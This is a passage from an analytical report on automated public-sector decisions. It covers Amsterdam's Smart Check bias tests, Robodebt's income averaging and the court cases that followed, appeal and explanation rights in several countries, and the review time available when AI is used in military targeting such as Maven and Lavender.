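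| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data warranted investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch. When groups differ in this way, making them equal on one measure generally makes them unequal on another. The difference may be partly an error, since it came from past investigators' judgements.

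The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then tried the model on about a year of recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

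Staff corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past applicants who had warranted investigation, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the reverse for applicants who had not warranted investigation. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

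In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than the old process and was hardly better at picking the right ones. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Accounts differ on how the pilot worked. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two directly. But according to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed the same applications.

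The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. Over half the cases in the training data warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 96 of the men and 117 of the women, the gap would have been 22 per cent. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in eight even if the model treated the sexes alike.

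Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, and these numbers partly support his case. But the city would have run the extra tests on people who needed the money. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had also warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unequal ones for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes. Dividing applicants by five yes-or-no characteristics produces 32 groups, so 1,600 applications would leave an average of 50 in each.

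Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. It went back to screening by caseworkers, although its own tests had found them to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". His description is fair, because the city has several times postponed a promised report on bias among its caseworkers.

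### What the reporters could see

Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for its model's code and documents in early 2023, and the city supplied them at once. In other investigations, the newsroom had fought for more than a year to get similar material. Rotterdam admitted that it had never tested its model for bias against vulnerable groups, and France's family benefits agency admitted that it had never audited its model for bias.

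Data protection law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests that the city ran on the real data, and they received only totals. The totals covered eight ways of dividing applicants, three sets of data, and the model before and after reweighting.

The code alone would have shown them which characteristics the model used and let them score imaginary applicants, but it would not have shown how often the model was wrong about real ones. The totals let them confirm the city's findings and discover that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and that reweighting had widened this gap. The city had not looked for this difference.

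The reporters had to trust the city to run the tests honestly. They saw no sign that the city had altered any numbers, but it could not reproduce its own split between training and test data, and some results differed from its published report by more than rounding would explain. A sealed copy of the model and data, made on the day of each test, would have prevented that problem. A state auditor with legal power to inspect the records would not have needed the city to run the tests.

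### Public registers

Outsiders can ask for a system's code only if they know the system exists. Public registers list the automated systems that agencies use, normally with a description of their purpose and data. The Dutch Algorithm Register has an unusually detailed entry for Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness*, which sets out the data sources, the impact assessments and each step that involves an employee.

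The entry marks the system as out of use since September 2023, but still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it picks out applications better than staff do. The pilot contradicted both claims. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the pilot, and someone who read only that page would not learn why Amsterdam gave up the model.

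Many systems are missing from public registers. Of the 433 AI systems that the Netherlands Court of Audit counted in 2024, about 5 per cent were in the Dutch register. Britain made its register compulsory for government departments in 2024, but in January 2025 a parliamentary committee counted only 33 records. US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, so the inventory doesn't cover targeting software such as Maven. It also leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people, so it would omit a debt calculator like Centrelink's.

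Australia has looked for the rule-based systems too. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom of information, searched the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* gives the results:

| What the agency published | Agencies |
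|---|---|
| It uses automated decisions | 4 (17%) |
| A reference to them, without confirming their use | 9 (39%) |
| Nothing about them | 10 (43%) |

The last row looks worse than it is, because an agency may have permission to automate decisions without doing so. OAIC found outside evidence of automation at only one of those ten agencies. It described an unnamed regulator whose website covered its use of AI but not the program that calculated its fees. OAIC searched only public sources and did not ask the agencies, so the review does not show how many of the other nine automate decisions.

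The four agencies that disclosed their use of automation included Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink and has a web page about its automation. The four did not make clear how the software reached decisions, and none of the 23 agencies had published a policy on the subject. In 2023, the commission of inquiry into Robodebt had recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts.

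A public register that gave only a short list of systems would not have exposed the income averaging behind Robodebt. It would have helped more if each entry had given the rule, the number of decisions each month, and the error rate and date of the latest sample. An agency that had no sample would then have had to publish its entry with the last two fields blank.

### Who has to act on a finding

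Auditors and reporters can rarely order an agency to change anything. What happened after they found a fault depended largely on whether a particular person had to respond by a particular date:

| Check | Who had to act | By when | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of draft veterans' decisions | The judge | Before issuing the decision | No appreciable fall in appeals or reversals |
| GAO's audit of the Board | The Board's chairman | No date in the recommendations | All four recommendations still open about a year later |
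| Smart Check pilot | The city official for social affairs | After the pilot | He stopped it within months |
| OAIC's review | Each agency | No date in the recommendations | Consultation on new guidance |

A deadline was not enough at the Board, where the attorneys' standard let most faults through. After GAO's audit, the Board began involving more than one official in calculating its accuracy rate and required judges to answer the reviewers in writing. But it rejected the recommendation to study whether its judges decide similar cases alike, saying that judges must be independent. Software has no claim to independence, so an agency would need a better reason to refuse a test of its program's consistency.

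In Australia, the review has at least led to a new draft of the official guidance. The Department of Education's *Consultation on revisions to part 13 of the FOI Guidelines*, a response to that draft, acknowledges that the draft would significantly change what agencies publish. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, from 10 December 2026 organisations covered by the Privacy Act must also disclose in their privacy policies when a program makes or substantially shapes decisions that significantly affect people.

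Amsterdam acted faster because it had treated the model as a trial. It had said beforehand what it would measure, it could return to the old process the next day, and Groot Wassink had to answer to the city council. Once an agency has dismissed its caseworkers and signed a ten-year contract, stopping is far more expensive, which makes a critical audit easier to ignore.

Wrong decisions accumulate while an agency delays responding to an audit finding. If it sends 20,000 letters a week and 5 per cent are wrong, each week of delay adds 1,000 wrong decisions. An official who grants the software permission for six months could refuse to renew it until the agency answers the open findings, and could lower the daily limit on decisions in the meantime. The auditor would have to mark which findings block renewal, because minor ones, such as an outdated register entry, would not justify stopping people's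 payments.

The auditor should also ask the agency to correct past decisions affected by an error. If a program has misread one kind of payslip, the agency can search its records for everyone with that kind of payslip, which it could never do for a tired official's mistakes. An agency that has to fix only the program may well leave in place the debts that the error has already produced.

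## Notice, appeal, courts and repayment

In principle, a person who owes a debt raised by an automated system has several protections. The agency must tell her what it has decided and why. She can ask an official to reconsider, then appeal to a tribunal or go to court, and if she wins she should get her money back. These protections are harder to provide when software decides quickly. The agency may take her money before she hears of the debt, repeat an error hundreds of thousands of times before a judge considers it, and cause more appeals than a tribunal can hear. Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong at almost every one of these steps.

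### How averaging created debts

Suppose a shop worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13. She reported her income correctly, so Centrelink paid her the full benefit of, say, A$500 a fortnight. The tax office told Centrelink only that she had earned A$26,000 that year. If she did not send in her payslips, the software spread this sum evenly over 26 fortnights:

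| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The last row assumes that she can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce her benefit by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450. Over 13 fortnights the debt would be A$5,850, and the 10 per cent recovery fee that Centrelink often added would bring it to A$6,435. She owed nothing, because she never earned the A$1,000 attributed to each fortnight on benefits.

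Averaging also understated her income while she was working, but that didn't help her because she claimed no benefit then. The method works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight but fails for casual workers, students with summer jobs and people who have just lost work. Many people who claim benefits for part of a year are in one of these groups.

### Losing money before hearing of the debt

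The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 and found that the first letters were unclear and left out the special helpline's number. Some letters went to old addresses. Deanna Amato, who later brought the decisive court case, learned of her debt when the government took her tax refund. If 5 per cent of 20,000 weekly letters went to old addresses, 1,000 people a week would miss theirs, and the software would average their income because they had not replied.

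Michigan's MiDAS system penalized people even more harshly for not replying. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people had stopped using once they found work, and gave them about ten days to reply. It could find those who did not reply guilty of fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, and collected the money from wages and tax refunds. MiDAS also spread people's earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter so, like Robodebt, it could count income in weeks when they had not earned it.

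People who are notified late of a decision can lose their right to sue as well as their money. Anyone who wanted to sue the state of Michigan had six months to notify the state of the claim. A lower court counted the six months from the date of the fraud finding, which some people had not known about. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the period began only when the state took their money.

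In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. An agency can apply the same principle to debts by collecting nothing until it knows the person has received the letter. It could try a second address, call, or ask the person's bank to pass on a message. This would slow down collection from people who ignore their letters on purpose, but Centrelink's debts were not urgent.

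### What a refused applicant can find out

A letter that arrives on time must still tell the reader what to dispute. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines what people can learn about the software that Canada's immigration department uses to sort visitor-visa applications from abroad. A decision tree divides the applications by complexity and finds some straightforward applicants eligible. Officers still check whether those applicants are admissible, and they make every refusal.

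The department has published an impact assessment that rates the system Level II (moderate) and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". According to the assessment, the algorithm is not difficult to explain, but it gives little detail about which facts the software considers or what makes an application complex. The assessment mentions bias tests, audit trails and a log of overrides, many of which the department has not made public. Only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer.

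Officers do not know the sorting rules either, and they do not see the software's analysis. This protects them from automation bias, because they cannot defer to analysis they have not seen, but it also means they could not tell an applicant whether the sorting had affected her case.

To see how applicants cope, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums on Reddit. About 5 per cent fell into groups specifically about visitor visas. One post described a man who had applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and reported C$1,500 for his time in Canada. He was refused because his finances were insufficient for the trip, but the quoted passage of his refusal letter gave no figure for what would have been enough. Other users, trying to work out the criteria from one another's results, advised applicants to prove that they owned property or had a job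 to return to, and asked whether a US visa would help.

The forum users are not a representative sample, and their posts cannot show that the software caused any refusal. Since officers write the refusals, the department could fix the vague letters without changing the software. The posts are better evidence about delay. One woman needed her parents with her for a birth in November, and they had already been refused once. It makes little sense to rate the effects of a wrong decision as moderate and reversible when the visit would be useless a month later.

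### Rights to an explanation

When software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15 of the EU's GDPR lets the person affected ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, which of her personal data the check had used and how, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

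The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. National law cannot automatically exclude trade secrets from disclosure. A government supplier should therefore find it difficult to refuse every question by citing its contract.

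France goes further for public decisions. Since 2016, French agencies have had to tell people, on request, which data an algorithm used, how it weighted the data in their case and how much it contributed to the decision. This applies even when an official made the final decision, with exceptions for matters such as national security.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which an official takes part. A person can ask a public body for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements if the body based the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and she believes it significantly harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

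Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. That date seems unchanged, because the July 2026 amendments delayed the high-risk rules, which are in a different chapter of the Act. But the delayed chapter also contains the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk, so an agency could argue that nobody can use Article 86 against its benefits software until December 2027. A court may have to settle the question.

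The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions. However, its Constitution forbids the government to take someone's property without due process, and a secret formula can be hard to reconcile with that requirement. In Idaho, a formula cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities, and the state at first refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. Its disclosure later showed that officials had discarded about two-thirds of the records they had collected to build it, because the data were poor. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court held that the state's method of setting the budgets violated due process.

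Teachers in Houston challenged scores that a private company calculated from their pupils' test results. The school district could use the scores to dismiss them, but the company would not reveal enough for the teachers to check them. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their due process claim to go to trial, and the district settled by agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. Because the case settled, it is a weaker precedent than the Idaho ruling. Both cases also involved people who could lose something they already had, a care budget in Idaho and a job in Houston. A foreigner applying for a visa from abroad generally cannot rely on due process in the same way.

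### The right to a human decision

An explanation helps little if nobody will reconsider the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers the same solely automated decisions as Article 15, gives people a right not to be subject to them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person may demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

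Public agencies mostly use the third exception, under which the authorising law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people. The article does not list them. The GDPR's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, mention human intervention and an explanation, but recitals are not binding on their own. A benefit claimant may therefore have to look in her own country's law to find out what she can demand.

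The Court of Justice has partly closed the loophole for agencies that have an official approve the software's decisions. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates the probability that people will repay their debts, argued that it made no decisions because banks decided whether to lend. In 2023 the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency could not escape Article 22 merely because an official signs whatever the software recommends. A claimant would still have to prove how strongly the official relied on the recommendation, and she would need the agency's records of overrides and of the time spent reviewing each case to do so.

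Britain loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the general restriction on solely automated decisions with permission to make them, provided that people receive information about the decision and can comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The relevant provisions took effect in February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. They could use this power to decide whether the official who spends 84 seconds on each file is meaningfully involved.

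Giving people a right to human review on request takes far fewer officials than reviewing every case. If one in ten of 20,000 weekly recipients asked for a half-hour review, the agency would need 29 officials instead of 286. The other 18,000 would get no review, and those who most need one may be the least able to ask. The reviewer must also be free to question the method, or she will average the shop worker's income again and confirm the same debt.

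Michigan's fraud findings show that some human involvement can help without solving the problem. The state eventually reviewed the findings and reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made alone. (The 93 per cent that Ng gives apparently comes from an earlier, partial review.) It reversed 44 per cent of another 22,589 in which people had taken some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not measure exactly how many errors the staff prevented.

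In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to choose claims for officials to check. A non-Dutch nationality could raise a claim's risk score, and officials were not told why the model had picked a particular family. Under the all-or-nothing rule they applied, a parent who had not paid a small part of her own contribution could have to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this rule until October 2019. A right to a human decision would have done little to help these parents, because people had already made the decisions and judges had approved them.

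### Too many appeals, and too narrow ones

An independent tribunal may notice what an agency's own officials miss, if it has time. Suppose the agency sends 20,000 letters a week, 3 per cent of the recipients appeal, and the tribunal can hear 200 cases a week. The tribunal receives 600 appeals a week, so its backlog grows by 400. After a year, 20,800 people are waiting, and a new appeal will take two years to reach a hearing. A larger tribunal would help, but the agency could also stop sending letters until the tribunal has heard the first few appeals about the method.

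South Africa kept appeals over its Social Relief of Distress grant quick by making them almost useless. The grant, introduced in May 2020, pays poor working-age adults R370 (about US$23) a month. Regulations of April 2022 required people to apply online and let the social security agency check their means against government databases and bank accounts. The bank check counted every deposit as income. If a woman's sister sent her R700 to buy medicine for their mother, the agency would refuse her the grant because the deposit exceeded the monthly income limit of R624.

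She could appeal, but the regulations forbade her to submit any evidence that she had not included in her application, such as a pharmacy receipt or a letter from her sister. According to Briefly News' *SASSA Confirms SRD Grant Payment Dates for November and Extension Until 2028*, applicants must also file a separate appeal for every month the agency rejects them. A person whose name stayed in an outdated employment database could therefore need twelve appeals a year to correct one mistake.

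Two civil society groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules. They described a database error rate of 33 per cent and an appeal rejection rate of 99 per cent as signs of a broken system (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Both figures come from one side of the case. A high rejection rate could mean that the original decisions were right, but it shows very little either way when people cannot submit new evidence.

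Judge Twala (2025) of the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the groups in January 2025. Both sides accepted that the government's databases were unreliable, and he found it absurd to expect applicants to keep them up to date. He declared both checks unconstitutional, calling the "fully automated" bank check unfair and unreasonable. The government also conceded that appeals were too narrow, and he fixed the appeal rule by deleting "not" from "may not submit any evidence".

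The government's defence deserves some weight. The Treasury argued that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud, that no other method could show people's income as reliably as the bank check, and that a broader appeal could correct the mistakes. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that the Department of Social Development called the check one of its most effective and accurate methods. Twala agreed that the risk of abuse was huge, but he concluded that the government kept using the checks to pay fewer people, which the law did not allow.

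The effect of the checks themselves is hard to measure. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes the fall to the digital application process. But the same regulations also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so many people may have lost the grant under a stricter rule that the software applied correctly.

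The ruling had had little practical effect by late 2026. Twala had refused to give the government two years to fix the problems, but in March 2025 he let it appeal because the case was complex and serious, according to Damons (2025), in *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends the order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Treasury said complying would cost up to R139 billion a year, and that the judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. The judges reserved judgment, and had still not ruled when the department later briefed Parliament, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. About eight million people were receiving the grant, which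 the government has extended until March 2028.

### How Robodebt reached a court

An Australian tribunal member found the fault early, but his decisions had almost no effect. In March 2017, eight months after the launch, Terry Carney of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that Centrelink could not prove a debt by averaging annual income. He ruled the same way in several more cases that year. The department accepted each ruling without appealing, but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not cite them. In September 2017 the government did not renew Carney's appointment.

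Ministers and officials had also received warnings from their own lawyers. The royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging did not comply with the law. The next year's Cabinet proposal still said no new legislation was needed. In 2018 an outside law firm advised the department that the method was unlawful, and the department left the advice in draft. The commission also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, whose 2017 report accepted the scheme's basic method.

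A test case could also fail to produce a ruling if the government dropped the debt. Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court in early 2019, and Centrelink then recalculated her debt as zero, which left the judge little to decide. Amato's case was harder to end this way because the government had already taken her tax refund and she could claim interest on it. The government conceded in November 2019, shortly after the Solicitor-General had advised that averaging was unlawful. The Court declared her debt invalid, more than three years after the scheme began.

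An agency has good reason to settle with anyone who might win, because it can pay one person a few thousand dollars and keep collecting from the others. Letting organisations sue in the public interest makes this tactic harder, since paying one grant would not end a claim brought by the Institute for Economic Justice. EU data protection law also lets people ask a non-profit to bring claims for them.

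### Repayment and consequences

After Amato's case, the government refunded people without requiring each of them to sue. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million, and it could use Centrelink's records to find most of the people it owed. Those affected then sued together for compensation in a class action. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in June 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million, less than A$300 per person on average.

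The royal commission later uncovered evidence that was new to the class action's lawyers, who used it to reopen the case, alleging that senior officials had knowingly abused their powers. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. That is roughly A$1,000 per person, and for many the agreement came eight or nine years after the letter. Money could not repair all the harm described to the commission, which heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts.

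The people who had designed and defended the scheme faced milder and slower consequences. The commission's 2023 report found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. The report also found that another minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Both men had left Parliament by early 2024.

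In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. Two of them, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, had headed the department that ran the scheme. The service could reprimand, fine or demote only those who still worked there. The national anti-corruption body initially declined to investigate six people referred by the royal commission. It reversed that decision in February 2025, after its inspector found fault with the way it was made. These delays bear out Bovens's concern about officials who leave before anyone discovers that their policy has failed.

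The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair in January 2021, after a parliamentary committee had described it as an unprecedented injustice. The government promised each affected parent at least €30,000, far more than the Australian payments. But parents had to apply, and officials had to examine each application. Nearly 70,000 applied, the authority recognised more than 40,000 as victims, and many waited years for a decision on further damages. An agency can use its own records to correct debts calculated with a wrong formula in weeks, but working out how a debt affected someone's marriage, health or business takes as much attention as the original decision should have received.

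The state can immediately refund the money it wrongly took and pay a fixed sum in compensation, then let people with greater losses ask for more. The fixed sum will be too much for some and too little for others, but nobody has to wait for a caseworker to get their refund.

### Whether individual rights can cure mass errors

The law scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need, since those harmed by an algorithm usually want someone to act rather than explain. Rights that people must exercise individually also leave most errors uncorrected. In the earlier example of 26,000 wrong decisions in half a year, 23,400 would remain wrong even if one person in ten appealed and all of them won.

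The record of litigation is better than this arithmetic suggests, though only in some conditions:

| Scheme | Who challenged it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | One recipient, then a class action | Refunds from the agency's records, then compensation |
| MiDAS | Groups of accused workers | The state stopped unreviewed automated findings and paid damages |
| Idaho's care budgets | A class of people with disabilities | The state had to replace its formula |
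| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents, one at a time, for years | Little, until journalists and members of parliament took up the affair |
| South Africa's relief grant | Two organisations, in the public interest | Both checks held unconstitutional, with an appeal pending |

Individual rights can help correct errors that affect many people. Amato's claim for a small sum of interest helped end a method that had affected hundreds of thousands. Carney's decisions were just as clear about the law, but they bound the department only in the cases before him. The Dutch parents mostly lost because the highest court accepted the rule. Class actions reached more people, but slowly.

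Courts also don't always order repayment. Twala required plans to fix late payments and raise the grant, but he didn't order back payments for people the automated checks had wrongly refused. Back payments might have given some of them thousands of rand. Finding these people would be difficult, because the agency's databases had contributed to the wrongful refusals and its bank check had never recorded why anyone received a deposit.

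Individual appeals still provide useful information, since the shop worker is most likely to have the payslip that shows what is wrong with averaging. The difficulty is applying what her case shows to everyone else's debts. A legislature could require an agency that loses a tribunal case about its method to appeal within 28 days or stop using the method, and to recheck earlier decisions that relied on it. The royal commission recommended a milder version, in which the tribunal would publish its important social security decisions and the department would have to identify them.

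A single tribunal member can be wrong, and stopping a lawful scheme would cost the state money it is owed. The agency could protect itself by appealing at once and asking a higher court to decide quickly. If this rule had applied to Carney's first decision, the Australian government would have had to defend averaging before a higher court or abandon it by April 2017, about two and a half years before it conceded Amato's case.

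## Military targeting with AI: review time and responsibility

Refunds and appeals cannot help someone killed by a missile, so in military targeting nearly all the protection has to come before the strike. The US military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, lets officers consider far more targets in a day than they once could. A Patriot crew has to decide quickly because a missile may be on its way, but officers using Maven may be choosing buildings that have stood for years, and their deadline may come only from the plan of attack.

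### From sensor data to a strike

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its armed forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, describes the resulting software using public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. In simplified form, a strike goes through these steps:

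| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Decide which sources and records to feed in |
| Detect | Draws a yellow box around a possible target | Confirm or reject the label |
| Nominate | Puts the object on a list with what is known about it | Judge whether it is a lawful and useful target |
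| Choose a weapon | Ranks the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike | Pick one |
| Approve | Passes on the file and the order | Lawyers advise, and a commander approves or refuses |
| Strike | Shows live images of the site | Crews fire, and analysts assess the damage |

Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into the system in 2024.

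A target can enter this process in two ways. The software may detect it in live images, or it may already be in an intelligence database, where an analyst entered it years ago. Better image recognition makes the live detections more reliable, but it does not improve an old database entry unless someone compares the entry with a new image.

Even a correct detection may give little information about who is there. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a US special forces raid in Syria in October 2019 on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. One passenger, a labourer named Barakat, lost his right arm, and his two friends died. He said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never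 released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Language models have since added two main abilities, according to CSIS: users can question the system in ordinary language, and the models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. A former technology chief for Maven said the models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft possible courses of action. The models have come from Anthropic, whose Claude was the first model from a leading AI company to run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

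An approving officer can compare a yellow box with the picture under it in a few seconds. To check a paragraph about the enemy's intentions, she would have to open the reports behind it, which takes the time the paragraph was supposed to save. If she doesn't open them, she is in much the same position as the Australian minister who read only a summary of the documents he had to consider.

### Who says how fast it is

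Claims about Maven's speed come from people with different interests, and they measure different things:

| Claim | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, ten times what was possible before | CSIS | Targets struck |
| Ten times faster with image recognition, and a further five times with language models | An unnamed US official, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* | "Targeting speed" |
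| About 20 people matched a unit of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq | An assessment of US Army exercises in 2023–24 | Staff needed |
| One system instead of eight or nine | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief | Software used |
| Minutes instead of hours | Unnamed officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry | Preparing lists of proposed targets |

None of these figures gives the share of targets that were correct. CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but it cites no error rate to support this.

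The best argument for CSIS's view comes from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven. He estimates that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Suppose a target once took 100 minutes, including three minutes of analysis. Software that made the whole job ten times faster would cut it to 10 minutes, and the analyst could still spend three minutes on analysis. She might also analyse the evidence better with all of it on one screen.

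If the tenfold and fivefold gains in the table multiply, the work becomes 50 times faster and each target takes two minutes. That is less than the three minutes analysts once spent on analysis alone, so either software must now be doing part of the analysis or that part is no longer done. Cukor's percentages are a rough spoken estimate, but an armed force that claims a fiftyfold gain should be able to show which has happened.

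### A thousand targets in the first day

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages about 86 seconds per target, almost the same as the 84 seconds per file for the official with 300 files a day.

That figure would describe the actual review only if one authority had approved the targets one after another on the day itself. Several teams can work at the same time, and planners can prepare targets long before a war. The average depends heavily on both:

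| Teams working in parallel | Time available for review | Average time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 24 hours | 14 minutes |
| 1 | Two weeks, at 10 hours a day | 8 minutes |
| 10 | Two weeks, at 10 hours a day | 84 minutes |

The true average could also be shorter than 86 seconds at the most important stage. If a commander approved the whole list in a two-hour meeting, he would have had about seven seconds for each target, however long his staff had spent. The slowest stage also limits how fast a list can move, unless people skip that stage. For example, having ten teams of image analysts would not speed up a legal review done by only two lawyers.

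The Pentagon has not published the figures needed to determine how carefully people reviewed the targets. Outsiders would need to know how many people reviewed the list, when each target first appeared on it, how long each stage took and how many proposed targets the reviewers rejected. Knowing how many targets came from new detections and how many from old databases would also help. Publishing these figures would not reveal the locations of future strikes, though the Pentagon might reasonably worry that an enemy could use the staffing figures to estimate how fast U.S. forces can fight.

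### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about the war in Gaza. The officers said that an Israeli system called Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At its peak it had marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each, mainly to check that the person was a man.

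An officer making that check would notice if the software had marked a woman by mistake, but would not learn that a man only shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old telephone, however long the check took.

According to the same reporting, the army approved broad use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If the checkers could recognise a militant, the sample let the army estimate how many names were wrong, but not identify which of the unchecked ones were. If the rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them did not belong on the list.

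The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the definitions in international law and in the army's own stricter rules. Both accounts may be partly true, since officers under pressure can spend only 20 seconds on an independent examination that the rules require. Only records of how long analysts spent on each name, and what material they opened, could show whether they followed the rules.

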